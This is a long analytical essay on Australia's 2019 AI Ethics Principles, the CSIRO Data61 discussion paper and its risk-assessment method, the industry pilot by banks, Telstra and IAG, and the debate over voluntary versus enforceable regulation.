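# Australia's 2019 AI Ethics Principles and the CSIRO Data61 AI Roadmap

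## The April 2019 discussion paper and its method for assessing risk

In 2019 the Australian Government published three linked documents on artificial intelligence (AI), none of which had legal force. It released a discussion paper on ethics on 5 April and eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles on 7 November. It also published an AI Roadmap in November, which made the economic case for the technology.

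CSIRO, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation, is Australia's national science agency, and Data61 is its data and digital research arm. The industry department, then called the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science, is responsible for federal business and science policy. CSIRO is part of the department's portfolio and receives its parliamentary funding through the department. Data61 wrote the discussion paper, which the department funded. The department then collected public comment, issued the principles, and worked with Data61 on the roadmap.

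### The 2018 budget

The work began with the federal budget of May 2018, which gave AI A$29.9 million over four years. In the budget papers, quoted in ICT Career's *Budget brings STEM boost*, the government promised a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national AI ethics framework. The technology roadmap became the AI Roadmap, and the ethics framework came out first as the discussion paper and then as the principles. Standards Australia, a separate body, took on the standards work and later released its own *Artificial Intelligence Standards Roadmap*, commissioned by the department.

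Ethics received a small part of the $29.9 million. According to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2018-19* (2018), $25.0 million was for the Cooperative Research Centres Program, which pays for joint research by companies and scientists. CSIRO's share was about $2.3 million. Everything outside the research centres, including all three promised products and some work in schools, shared about $4.9 million. Anna Johnston, a former deputy privacy commissioner of New South Wales, later complained on the website of her consultancy, Salinger Privacy (2019), that the principles had used a "big chunk" of the $29.9 million, but the budget figures rule that out.

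Karen Andrews, the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, launched the discussion paper and opened eight weeks of public comment. In the launch release, *Seeking feedback on ethics of artificial intelligence*, she said the government would use the paper and the responses to develop a national framework of principles and "practical measures". Companies were writing their own principles at the time, with mixed results. The day before the launch, Google confirmed that it was scrapping the AI ethics board it had set up a week earlier, Computerworld reported.

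### What the paper covered

The discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), defined AI as "a collection of interrelated technologies used to solve problems autonomously" and to pursue set objectives without explicit human guidance. Dawson and colleagues deliberately extended the definition beyond neural networks, which learn patterns from data, to much simpler automated decision systems, on the grounds that these also have large effects on people. The definition therefore covers a government computer that applies a fixed formula to a benefit claim.

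The discussion paper excludes military uses. It covers only "narrow" AI, which performs a specific function, and not "general" AI, which would match human intelligence across many fields. It excludes general AI as unlikely in the near future, but the summary says unlikely for "the coming few decades" and the introduction says only "by 2030". The paper doesn't specify which horizon it means, so it is unclear how long the framework should last.

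Before writing the discussion paper, the team held workshops in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth with 91 invited people. Of these, 62 per cent came from industry, 22 per cent from universities and 16 per cent from government. Those three categories cover all the participants, so there was no category for community groups or people subject to automated decisions, although community organisations sat on the steering committee.

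### Arguing from cases

Dawson and colleagues argue from real incidents and include little philosophy. They describe several cases in each chapter, and a table in the summary links the main ones to the principles they illustrate.

One case in the discussion paper concerns a de-identified health dataset published in 2016 on data.gov.au, the government's public data site. Researchers identified individuals by combining it with other public information, and the dataset was soon taken down. The discussion paper describes no AI in this case, but includes it because software that finds patterns makes re-identification easier, so a dataset that looks anonymous today may not remain anonymous.

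In another case, the school district in Houston, Texas, bought a system that estimated each teacher's effect from students' test scores over time, and dismissed teachers whom the system rated ineffective. The software was proprietary, so the teachers could not examine how it calculated their scores. Their union sued, and the court treated this secrecy as a potential violation of the teachers' civil rights. The district settled and stopped using the system. Dawson and colleagues drew four principles from the case: fairness, transparency, contestability (the ability of affected people to challenge a system's use or output) and accountability.

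The most instructive case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It turns the answers to 137 questions into a score out of ten. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, used the same data to reply that a given score meant the same rate of reoffending in both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's finding was also correct.

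Suppose, using invented numbers, that in two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those with a "high" score reoffend and 20 per cent of those with a "low" score do. A given score then predicts the same rate of reoffending in both groups. If 50 people in the first group score high, 20 of its 60 non-reoffenders, or 33 per cent, are wrongly labelled high-risk. If only 20 people in the second group score high, the figure is 8 out of 72, or 11 per cent. When the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, equalising one of these measures will usually make the other unequal. Dawson and colleagues accepted that satisfying every measure of fairness is sometimes mathematically impossible. However, their draft principle only forbids "unfair discrimination", which gives the designer of a tool like COMPAS no guidance on which measure to choose.

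A method like this depends on getting the cases right, and the paper is shaky on this point. A submission by Johnston and two other privacy specialists, endorsed by eleven colleagues and published by Salinger Privacy, objected to the paper's treatment of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Dawson and colleagues concluded from the case that following the letter of the law may not be enough. The specialists pointed out that Facebook had not followed the law, since the British and Canadian privacy regulators had both found breaches.

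### The missing Australian case

The cases leave out a major Australian example of automated decision-making, the already notorious welfare debt scheme known as robodebt. An algorithm compared people's welfare payments with averaged income figures instead of their actual earnings and issued debt notices automatically. Averaging can make somebody with irregular work look as if they earned money in weeks when they earned none. Hayes, in *What Robodebt teaches us about responsible AI*, puts the debt that the government unlawfully claimed at $1.763 billion and blames the lack of human oversight and the denial of transparency and contestability to people who challenged their debts.

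Dawson and colleagues did not discuss the scheme, although it fits their definition of AI. But they quoted the section of social security law that treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's secretary, and they noted, citing a tax case, that automated decisions had reached Australian courts. After describing the Houston case, they wrote that "similar cases will likely emerge in Australia in future".

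The paper's reference list makes the omission of robodebt odder. The summary table credits the Houston case, which involved Texan teachers, to a "US Senate" committee. The matching reference is a 2017 report by the *Australian* Senate's Community Affairs Committee on the "Better Management of the Social Welfare System initiative", which is the inquiry into robodebt. This appears to be a clerical slip, but it shows that the team had the report, and the paper doesn't explain why it leaves out the scheme. AUSCL (2023), a network of professionals and academics in technology and law, later argued in a submission that the harms of robodebt could have been avoided if the government had applied basic criteria for trustworthy automated systems. The discussion paper was meant to supply such criteria and could have tested them on robodebt.

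### The eight draft principles

From the cases the authors moved to eight "core principles", which they described as goals that define whether a system is operating ethically:

1. *Net benefits.* The system must bring people benefits greater than its costs.
2. *Do no harm.* Nobody should design a civilian system to harm or deceive people, and its users should keep bad outcomes to a minimum.
3. *Regulatory and legal compliance.* The system must meet every relevant international, federal, state and local obligation.
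4. *Privacy protection.* People's "private data" must stay confidential, and organisations must prevent harmful data breaches.
5. *Fairness.* The system must not discriminate unfairly against individuals, communities or groups, and its training data needs particular care.
6. *Transparency and explainability.* People must know when an algorithm affects them and what information it uses.
7. *Contestability.* Affected people must have an efficient way to challenge the algorithm's use or its output.
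8. *Accountability.* The people and organisations behind an algorithm should be identifiable and should answer for its impacts.

The last two principles appear in two versions. In the summary, people have a right to challenge an algorithm whenever it "impacts a person", but in chapter 7, which sets out the framework itself, it must *significantly* impact a person. The summary also makes organisations answerable for impacts "even if the impacts are unintended", words that chapter 7 omits. Both changes narrow the duty, and the second concerns the most common kind of harm, since few organisations intend to hurt anyone. The first consultation question asked whether these were the right principles, so respondents could have been answering about different versions.

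The privacy specialists also objected to the wording of two principles. They wrote that the second should not be called "do no harm", because it makes only a weaker promise to minimise harm. The fourth refers to "private data", but Australian privacy law protects "personal information", which is a much wider class, so a reader might think that the law covers only secrets.

### Nine tools

Goals alone were not enough, the authors conceded, and they added a toolkit of nine measures.

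Three of these tools check a system for problems. An *impact assessment* is a documented review of whom the system may affect and what its owner will do about harms. It was modelled on a scheme by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, under which public agencies would publicly list their automated systems and let outside researchers test them. In an *internal or external review*, specialists check a system against the principles and the law. The discussion paper describes this as especially useful for AI that Australian organisations buy ready-made from abroad. A *risk assessment* sorts systems by how dangerous they are, so that the most dangerous get the most scrutiny. The paper also raises an objection to risk assessment: perhaps the ordinary level of checking should be good enough for every system.

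*Best practice guidelines*, *industry standards* with training or certification, and *collaboration* between business and universities are meant to raise the general level of practice. Dawson and colleagues noted that electricians and plumbers need certificates, while data scientists had no agreed accreditation. Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, had proposed a voluntary certificate for ethical AI.

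Of the remaining tools, *monitoring* checks whether a system is still accurate, fair and suited to its task, and *consultation* gathers the views of the public and of specialists. *Recourse mechanisms* give people affected by a system a way to appeal. British law already provided a working model for these, giving anyone subject to a fully automated decision a month to ask for a reconsideration or for a new decision that is not solely automated.

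Much of the toolkit describes things that somebody could build, but *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* does not specify who should build them or which organisations would have to use them.

### How the risk assessment works

The risk assessment is the exception, because Data61 did build it, and it was the only part of the paper that a company could have used immediately. Its three tables fill three pages at the end of chapter 7. The paper describes it as "just one example framework" and a preliminary guide, which is a fair defence against some of the criticisms below.

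A user starts with the factor table, which has eight columns: privacy, fairness, physical harm, contestability, accountability, legal compliance, transparency, and the number of people affected. Each column gives five descriptions, from harmless to grave, and the user picks the one that fits. Under privacy, a system is "insignificant" if it uses no private or sensitive data, "minor" if it uses a small number of people's private data, and "critical" if it uses a major database of private or sensitive data, such as health data.

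The user then combines the severity with the likelihood of harm in a risk matrix, a table that gives one level of risk.

| Severity | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Minor | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Major | High | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
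| Critical | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme |

The third table lists the actions for each level of risk. Low risk requires internal monitoring, testing and a review of industry standards. Moderate risk adds a plan to reduce the risk, an impact assessment, and internal and external review. High risk adds outside monitoring, specialist consultation, legal advice, a detailed plan for appeals and opting out, and extra staff to handle them. The entry for extreme risk is "Unacceptable risk", with no actions listed.

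A hospital system that reads brain scans and draws on a large database of patient records rates as "critical" on privacy. The matrix then gives a risk of "extreme", which is unacceptable, at four of the five levels of likelihood. If the user judges the harm to be "rare", the risk is "high" and the hospital may go ahead with the full set of safeguards. The result therefore depends on whether the user chooses "rare", and the tables give no guidance on that choice. "Rare" may be a fair rating for a data breach at a well-run hospital, but the privacy column describes the use of the records, which is certain to happen.

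### Where the method breaks

The matrix has five levels of severity, but the factor table uses only four, omitting "moderate". In the factor table's third row, where a reader would expect "moderate", five columns repeat "minor" and three have "major". No system can therefore be placed in the matrix's "moderate" row, and the next rating above "minor" is "major", where the risk is always at least "high".

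The discussion paper handles likelihood even less well. It labels two columns of the factor table, legal compliance and transparency, as measures of likelihood. This makes some sense, since an opaque system on untested legal ground is more likely to go wrong. But both columns use the same severity words as the rest of the table, while the matrix needs likelihood terms such as "rare" or "possible". A user could try matching the scales, so that "insignificant" becomes "rare" and "minor" becomes "unlikely". However, the transparency column rates even a well-behaved neural network as "minor", so harm from the hospital's system would be "unlikely", and the matrix rates unlikely harm of critical severity as extreme risk. On this reading, nobody could acceptably run a neural network on a major health database, yet chapter 5 says that a similar Chinese program, which predicted recovery from coma,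 could be of "immense value".

They could not weigh that value, because the assessment has no column for their first principle, net benefits. It covers "do no harm" only as physical harm, so a teacher's lost job has no obvious place. It also has no rule for combining the eight ratings into one. If the worst rating decides, as seems to have been the intention, any application with a national audience is "critical", and a spelling checker that half the country uses would be banned unless its harms were "rare".

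The method gives mixed results on the paper's own cases. It correctly rates the Houston case "critical" for contestability, because the teachers could neither opt out nor change the outcome. COMPAS may well score badly too, but for the wrong reason. The fairness column covers whether people can opt out and how many people's human rights are at stake, but not differences in error rates between groups, which ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about. The method does worst on the health dataset, whose publishers believed that it identified nobody and so could in good faith have rated its privacy risk "insignificant".

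The actions also fit poorly with the principles. An appeals plan becomes necessary only at high risk, but under the summary's version of contestability, people can challenge any algorithm that affects them. Legal advice also becomes necessary only at high risk, though every system has to comply with the law.

The privacy specialists criticised the role of consent, and I think this is the most damaging criticism because it concerns the law rather than the layout.

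Under legal compliance, a system rates as "insignificant" if it has consent for its data and is in familiar legal territory, and "critical" if it uses large quantities of private data without consent. But the specialists explained that in Australian privacy law, consent is one of several exceptions to the limits on using personal information. Hospitals collect records to treat patients, so training an AI on them is a secondary use, and asking every patient is rarely practical. Hospitals are more likely to rely lawfully on a research exception, under which an ethics committee weighs the public interest. A hospital that did so would still rate as "critical", while a company whose users tick a consent box without reading it could claim the lowest rating. The specialists called the assessment "seriously misleading for its users, and not fit for purpose".

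The department did not repair the tables. When it issued its principles in November, Johnston noted, they came "without further explanatory or supporting material".

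## The eight principles of November 2019 and their trial by companies

The discussion paper drew 130 written responses from industry, universities and individuals, according to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*. Most supported having principles, but respondents also asked for more on security, for practical guidance and for consideration of extra regulation. The industry department's list of 7 November 2019 again had eight principles but no longer included three of the draft's eight, although Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, described the differences as slight.

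### What respondents found wrong or missing

Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches how to build ethics into AI systems, objected to the draft's structure. In *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019) argued that the draft mixed values with the means of achieving them. They proposed wellbeing, fairness and autonomy as the three basic values. They wrote that transparency is only a means, since passengers trust an aeroplane without seeing how it works. They also argued that obeying the law is a requirement and needs no principle of its own.

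The draft omitted autonomy. Caetano and Simpson-Young noted that a system could bring large, fairly shared benefits, give people no choice about using it, and still satisfy every draft principle. They also found that "net benefits" and "do no harm" overlapped, because a system that harms nobody cannot do more harm than good. Taken literally, "do no harm" would also discourage a system that helps thousands of people and slightly harms one. This objection applies more to the principle's title than to its text, which is milder.

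Caetano and Simpson-Young's main complaint was that the draft ignored trade-offs. A computer cannot follow the instruction "be fair". Somebody has to write a precise rule, such as maximising profit while keeping the profit margins on men and women within 10 per cent of each other, and so must decide how much profit to give up for greater equality. Some apparent trade-offs are false. For example, an agency that stops collecting data on gender to avoid discrimination may lose accuracy and discriminate anyway, because other data can stand in for gender. They also cited robodebt, which Data61 had left out, as a failure to measure the uncertainty in averaged incomes.

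Of the first two principles, the University of Melbourne (2019) supported "do no harm" but doubted "net benefits", because nobody can be sure in advance that a new technology's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks, and the answer depends on whose benefits count. It also wanted a broader idea of fairness, since using an automated system in criminal justice might be unfair even if the system did not discriminate.

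The university proposed four more principles: consent, accessibility for people with disabilities, enforceability, and a cheap remedy outside the courts. On consent, it noted that people who need particular software for work have little choice but to accept how it uses their data. It therefore wanted organisations to use data only in ways people have reason to expect and accept. It also asked for attention to robustness, because imperceptible changes to a few pixels can make a machine misread an image.

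Carolyn McKay (2019), a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, proposed a principle of legitimacy, meaning the authority a justice system earns by being able to justify its decisions. Her example was *State of Wisconsin v Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending discussed in the April paper. Loomis could check some of the information that went into his risk score but not how the software weighed it, because the court accepted that the formula was a trade secret. McKay argued that this left the defendant at a disadvantage against the state and unable to answer its case. The draft principles of transparency and contestability already covered much of this, but legitimacy would have added a reason for a court to refuse such a tool altogether.

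### What the final principles ask for

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) gives a short statement and a longer explanation of each principle. Together they ask an organisation to do the following:

1. *Human, social and environmental wellbeing.* Identify and justify the system's objectives, and account for its good and bad effects, including those outside the organisation.
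2. *Human-centred values.* Respect human rights, diversity and autonomy, and avoid deception, unfair manipulation and unjustified surveillance. Interference with some rights is permissible where it is reasonable, necessary and proportionate.
3. *Fairness.* Make the system inclusive and accessible, consult the people it may affect, and avoid unfair discrimination.
4. *Privacy protection and security.* Manage all the data that the system uses or generates, check that its inferences are sound, and guard against attack and misuse.
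5. *Reliability and safety.* Test and monitor the system to confirm that it still does its job, with safety measures in proportion to the risk.
6. *Transparency and explainability.* Tell people when AI significantly affects them, give reasonable justifications for outcomes, and let people find out when they are dealing with an AI system.
7. *Contestability.* Provide a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects a person, community, group or environment, with enough access to information to make the challenge effective.
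8. *Accountability.* Identify who is responsible at each phase of the system's life, consider how much human oversight it needs, and accept external review if it significantly affects people's rights.

Johnston complained that the principles arrived without explanatory material, but Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics 'trial'* reported that the government had also released a guide on how to apply them.

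### What changed from the draft

A principle on the wellbeing of society and the environment replaced both "net benefits" and "do no harm", much as Gradient Institute had suggested. Organisations no longer have to calculate whether a system's benefits exceed its costs, which few could do honestly. But the draft had set a test they could fail, because it ruled out any system whose costs exceeded its benefits and any civilian system designed to hurt people. The final text says organisations should see that negative impacts are "accounted for", which is a weaker demand than minimising them. The ban on deception remains only in the explanation of human-centred values.

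Dropping legal compliance from the list made it more coherent and changed nobody's legal duties. The privacy specialists had wanted ethics work to start with the law, but in practice a product team that works through the eight headings will find no prompt to ask a lawyer. The explanations call for compliance with only one body of law, anti-discrimination law.

The human-centred values principle added human rights and autonomy, which Gradient Institute had found missing from the draft. It also added language too broad to check, such as "Machines should serve humans, and not the other way around." The reliability and safety principle is easier to apply, and it filled a gap, because the draft did not directly require a system to work. The privacy principle no longer refers to "private data", the term the specialists had criticised. Its new title also includes security, though Communications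 Alliance, a telecommunications industry group, had wanted a separate security principle. The fairness principle added accessibility, as the University of Melbourne had asked, and omits the draft's warning about biased training data.

The department did not take up trade-offs, consent or enforceability. It also did not distinguish between government and business, although Caetano and Simpson-Young had argued that people have much less freedom to avoid a government system than a company's.

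Many of the changes also brought the list closer to the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, while the Australian consultation was still open, and Australia endorsed them. Commonwealth Bank's *The Australian business AI advantage* (2024) states that Australia based its list on them. That description fits the changes better than it fits the draft, which came out several weeks before the OECD's text.

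The OECD has five principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. All three of Australia's new headings have a counterpart there. Australia gave fairness, privacy and contestability their own headings, while the OECD puts privacy under human-centred values and the ability to challenge an outcome under transparency. A separate heading makes contestability harder to overlook. But the Australian list does not mention respect for the rule of law, which the OECD asks for and which comes close to McKay's principle of legitimacy.

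### "Should", "significantly" and "find out"

Dawson and colleagues used "must" in seven of their eight draft principles, and the department used "should" in all eight final principles. Neither document was binding, so the change removed no legal duty, and "must" in a voluntary code can mislead readers about the code's force. But the verb affects how a company judges its own work. Evidence that a system discriminates unfairly is a reason to stop using it under a principle that it "must not", whereas a manager can treat that evidence as one consideration among several if the wording is "should not".

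"Significantly" matters more, because it determines when contestability applies. According to the explanation, the threshold "will depend on the context, impact and application of the AI system". This is close to circular, since the threshold is supposed to measure impact. In practice the organisation decides, and it avoids having to build an appeals process if it finds that the impact is not significant.

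The disclosure principle has two levels. When AI significantly affects people, they should know about it. When an AI system engages with them, as a customer-service chatbot does, they should be able to find out, whatever the impact. The second duty applies very widely but requires less of companies, because they can wait for the customer to ask. The summary of the discussion paper had proposed that organisations inform everyone affected by an algorithm.

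The department later softened the first level as well. In 2019, as Computerworld recorded, disclosure was meant "to ensure people know" when AI was significantly affecting them. By August 2021, when Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* reproduced the list, disclosure was meant "so people can understand" when this was happening.

External review may be the strongest demand in the document. The principles say that organisations whose systems significantly affect individual rights should give independent oversight bodies timely, accurate and complete information. They do not name or create such a body, so the demand matters most in industries that already have a regulator or a complaints scheme.

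### Who took part in the trial

On the day of the launch, Andrews's *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* named five companies that would try them out: National Australia Bank (NAB), Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft, and Flamingo AI, which made AI assistant software.

Commonwealth Bank (2021) later called itself "one of six organisations" in the pilot. The sixth was almost certainly Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer. IAG (2020) announced a year after the launch that it had joined the businesses testing the principles. IAG had also supported the creation in 2018 of Gradient Institute, one of the draft's main critics, and later wrote that it had continued to sponsor the institute.

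The department published case studies of the pilot, which it now keeps in the National Library's Trove web archive.

### NAB's identity check

NAB tested a service from OCR Labs, a Sydney company, that lets customers prove who they are with a smartphone. The service captures an identity document, takes still images and video of the customer's face, and checks whether the face matches the document. NAB finished the test in December 2020, according to iTnews' *NAB pilots facial recognition for identity verification*.

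NAB chose not to automate the process fully. When the software could not verify somebody, it passed the request to a banker instead of rejecting it, so an error delayed a genuine customer but did not deny them an account. This safeguard does not cover impostors whom the software wrongly accepts. No banker sees those cases, so catching them depends on the bank's monitoring. NAB monitored each request during the pilot. It can also restrict suppliers from reusing the images for other purposes.

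The government's case study called this "a fairly low-risk use of AI". The same use might have rated higher under Data61's risk tables, since a bank that used face matching for all its customers could well build the kind of database rated "critical" for privacy. The tables were no longer in the framework by the time of the pilot, and the final principles included no other way to rate a system's risk.

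NAB reported that the pilot led it to merge some of its data and AI ethics processes and to give staff a way to seek advice on ethical risks.

### Commonwealth Bank's Bill Sense

Bill Sense is a feature of Commonwealth Bank's app that helps customers plan for regular bills up to 12 months ahead. It uses a customer's past payments to predict when the next bills will arrive and how much they will be. Finextra's *CBA puts AI ethics at centre of Bill Sense* reported the bank's account of how the feature met the principles. On privacy, the bank said it neither shares information with the companies that send the bills nor obtains any from them.

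On fairness, the bank argued that Bill Sense is less likely to be biased because it works the same way for everyone, regardless of personal or financial characteristics. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because predictions based on regular payments will probably be worse for people who pay irregularly, and they may be the people with the least money to spare. Gradient Institute had warned about this kind of reasoning in its example of the agency that stops collecting data on gender. The bank had a better safeguard in an internal service that checks whether its models affect groups differently, but Finextra's report gives no results from those checks.

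Commonwealth Bank has since adopted six AI principles of its own, which draw on the Australian and OECD lists. According to its *How can companies build trust in AI?*, they cover fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability, reliability and security, and environmental and social matters, but not contestability.

### IAG's text message

IAG's case is the most revealing, because three people who worked on it went through the principles one by one. *Predictive Total Loss* (Dolman, Sakai and You, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether a damaged car is a "total loss", which the insurer will write off instead of repairing. Customers had been waiting about 15 days on average for a total loss claim to conclude, often without knowing whether they would need a new car. The model uses the details customers give when making a claim, including their written description of the accident. If a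 total loss looks likely, IAG texts the customer a link to information about what happens next.

The team had to decide how confident the model should be before it triggered a message. A low threshold would warn more people in time but also alarm more people whose cars were repairable. The team judged false alarms the greater harm and chose a high threshold, at which about nine in ten messages were correct. Around 5,000 people had received a message when Dolman and colleagues wrote, which implies roughly 500 false alarms. The team reported no significant complaints, though customers who get a repaired car back after a false alarm have little reason to complain.

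Caetano and Simpson-Young had wanted the principles to address this kind of trade-off. IAG sensibly documented the choice and put it to the person responsible for the system, but the principles did not help IAG decide how many false alarms were acceptable.

The team's application of two of the eight principles depended on the word "significantly". Because the message only gave information and was not a decision about the claim, the team concluded that it did not significantly affect customers. They therefore put accuracy ahead of explaining the model, did not tell customers about the model in advance, and found that contestability "didn't need rigorous consideration". Customers could still use the complaints schemes that insurance regulation already required.

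That reading is reasonable for a text message, but it would be much less so for IAG's next plan, which was to predict liability for an accident and help validate claims automatically. IAG requires a new ethics evaluation when a system changes materially, but the company would again decide whether the impact had become significant.

### Telstra's rules for suppliers

Telstra used the pilot to work on how it buys AI. It wrote minimum standards requiring suppliers to answer questions about the data they trained a system on and whether they regularly assess it for bias, iTnews reported in *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use*. These standards became a policy that also covers AI built in-house. One identifiable person is now accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell a third-party system. A body with members from several parts of the company must approve any system that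 informs decisions with significant impacts on people.

Here "significant" determines which systems need internal approval before staff can use them, so Telstra has at least decided who checks those systems. The rule could matter a good deal, because the company had previously used AI to vet applicants for temporary jobs in its contact centres. Of the four cases, Telstra's gives the clearest evidence that the trial changed a company's procedures. Figures on how often the approval body has refused a system would be better evidence.

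### What the companies learned

In its August 2021 summary of the government's findings, Commonwealth Bank reported that companies buying AI recognised they could not outsource accountability for it. To meet the principles, they depended on their suppliers to explain how a model made decisions, what data it had been trained on and where it was likely to fail. Developers understood their systems but found it hard to manage the effects after a sale, when they no longer controlled how the buyer used them.

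The accountability principle does not resolve this. Under it, the people responsible for each phase should be identifiable, but it does not divide responsibility when a harm arises from both the design and the use. The Houston school district, which used secret scoring software, had been in the buyer's position. Telstra's questions to suppliers are a partial answer, but they probably work better for a company of Telstra's size than for a small business buying a standard product.

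The participants also found fairness hard to judge and measure. The final principle, like the draft, does not specify which of the competing measures to use, so each company had to choose for itself.

People outside the trial had similar difficulties. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), based on interviews with researchers and engineers at CSIRO, described a continuing gap between high-level principles and techniques that developers can readily use. *AI Principles to Practice* (2022), by the business-backed think tank CEDA, reported broadly the same problems from workshops with CEDA's members.

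This agreement makes the lessons about what companies found difficult fairly credible, particularly since companies have little incentive to publicise their difficulties. The evidence that the principles improved AI systems is much weaker, because the companies volunteered, chose which systems to test and described their own results. NAB, Commonwealth Bank and IAG all chose uses with fairly low stakes, unlike the sentencing and welfare decisions that had prompted much of the concern.

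The trial also had no comparison group. IAG already had its own AI ethics framework, and Commonwealth Bank credited its "well-established processes and governance", so both might have built the same products without the government's principles. IAG ran a randomised test, but it compared customers who did and did not receive the text message. Testing the principles would have required comparing similar projects with and without them.

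## Whether voluntary principles changed conduct, and who could enforce them

A company that ignored the AI Ethics Principles faced no penalty. The government did not appoint a regulator to enforce them, require companies to report how they applied them, or certify anyone. Data61's nine proposed tools had included certification and outside review, but the government made neither compulsory. The department called the principles aspirational and meant them to "complement – not substitute" existing regulation, in wording that CEDA reproduced.

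### The laws that applied anyway

Existing law overlapped with some of the principles. Organisations using AI had to obey privacy law, which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces, and consumer law, which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces. They also had to obey anti-discrimination law, under which people could complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission. If a recruitment firm's software unlawfully marked down women, the firm was liable whether or not it had adopted the principles. If the firm gave applicants no way to question their ranking, it fell short of the contestability principle, but that alone had no legal consequence.

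Consumer law gave companies a small reason not to mention the principles, because a company that claimed to follow them but did not risked a legal claim for misleading its customers.

Under the 2019 framework, new regulation was to follow only where there were "clear regulatory gaps" that the market had failed to close, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*.

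### The case for enforcement

Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, called the principles "a PR move" when they came out in November 2019. He told InnovationAus, a technology news site, that they were full of undefined buzzwords and would not affect how companies developed AI, since no company will say that what it does is bad for society.

That argument is strong against the wellbeing principle but much weaker against contestability, since a company either has an appeals process or does not. Telstra's new rules for suppliers also show that a willing company could turn the principles into procedures. But Telstra had volunteered for the trial, and Shetler's doubt was about companies in general.

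Monique Mann, a senior lecturer at Deakin University, had co-written the privacy specialists' submission. Sadler reported in *Govt AI ethics ignore our laws* that she thought the principles risked "ethics-washing", in which a company points to its ethics statement to avoid harder rules. Mann wanted the government to enforce existing laws and fund the regulators properly. Anna Johnston compared the government to someone who is asked to clear a minefield but instead puts up a sign telling people to tread carefully.

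The fullest criticism came from Roger Clarke, a consultant and visiting professor who had long sat on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation. Clarke's *Submission re AI Report* (2019) responded to the April draft, and part of its criticism applies only to that version. Clarke had collected 50 principles from about 30 earlier documents and found 12 of them (24 per cent) in the draft, compared with 74 per cent in the European Commission's guidelines. The score depends on Clarke's own list and counts every item equally. The final principles filled some of the gaps.

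Clarke also argued for regulation on grounds independent of the score, calling the assumption that self-regulation might be enough "at best quaint, and at worst disingenuous". AI systems, Clarke argued, can make errors that nobody can explain, investigate or correct, and responsibility for those errors is spread along a supply chain from the laboratory to the user. Existing laws become ambiguous or ineffective when applied to such systems. Where an action may cause serious harm and scientists do not agree that it is safe, Clarke held, the people taking the action should have to prove that it is. This precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof in the government's framework.

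Clarke proposed co-regulation, in which industry helps write the detailed rules and the law requires companies to follow them. Clarke thought the problems were still too poorly understood for Parliament to write detailed rules at once. The objection that a statute would have been premature in 2019 therefore does not rebut the proposal.

In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission also asked for more than principles. Its report made 38 recommendations (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights*, 2021). Sanderson and colleagues noted that these included legal accountability for the use of AI and an independent AI Safety Commissioner. Such a commissioner could have served as the external reviewer that the accountability principle did not name.

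The commission's research also showed a weakness in relying on complaints. CEDA cited the commission's finding that 46 per cent of Australians did not know the government used AI to make important decisions about them. People who do not know that AI was used to make a decision about them cannot challenge the result or take it to a regulator.

### The government's replies

In 2021 the government said the principles would stay voluntary. Jane Hume, then the minister for the digital economy, told a CEDA event that privacy law, consumer law and the existing commissioners already acted as guardrails, InnovationAus reported. She preferred a code that industry helped write and wanted to adopt, but said AI's spread across many industries made such a code harder to design.

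This partly answers Mann, who also wanted to rely on existing law but complained that regulators lacked the money to enforce it. It does not answer Clarke, who thought those laws would fail. The Australian Government later came close to agreeing with Clarke when, after a public consultation in 2023, it accepted in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur".

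Hume also praised the principles, saying they contained nothing that people would feel uncomfortable with and nothing "particularly onerous". Shetler had made nearly the same point as a criticism.

A department can revise voluntary principles much faster than Parliament can amend a law, which is another argument for them, but the department made little use of this advantage. It kept the same eight headings for six years, while chatbots came into everyday use, and its change to the disclosure principle weakened that principle. Co-regulation would also have allowed quick revision, because the detailed rules would have been outside the statute.

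Hume's last argument was that over-regulation could hold technology back. A stronger version, that developers will take their work offshore, applies better to rules on developing AI than to rules on using it. A start-up that can write software anywhere might well move. But a bank or an insurer with Australian customers must follow Australian rules on how it treats them even if it buys its software from abroad, and most of the companies in the 2019 trial were of this kind.

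### What surveys and interviews found

CEDA's workshops with its members in late 2021 and early 2022 give some idea of how far companies had got. In a poll of participants, 88 per cent said trust and consumer confidence in AI would be a high or very high priority for their organisation in the future, but only 12 per cent said it was a priority at the time. One participant said early talks on AI governance had been "put on hold in response to corporate activity".

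CEDA warned that its figures were not nationally representative, and that people who came to a workshop on responsible AI probably worked for organisations that cared about it more than most. With a random sample, the result would probably have been worse than 12 per cent. However, the poll was about priorities, and a company could treat customers fairly without making "trust" a priority.

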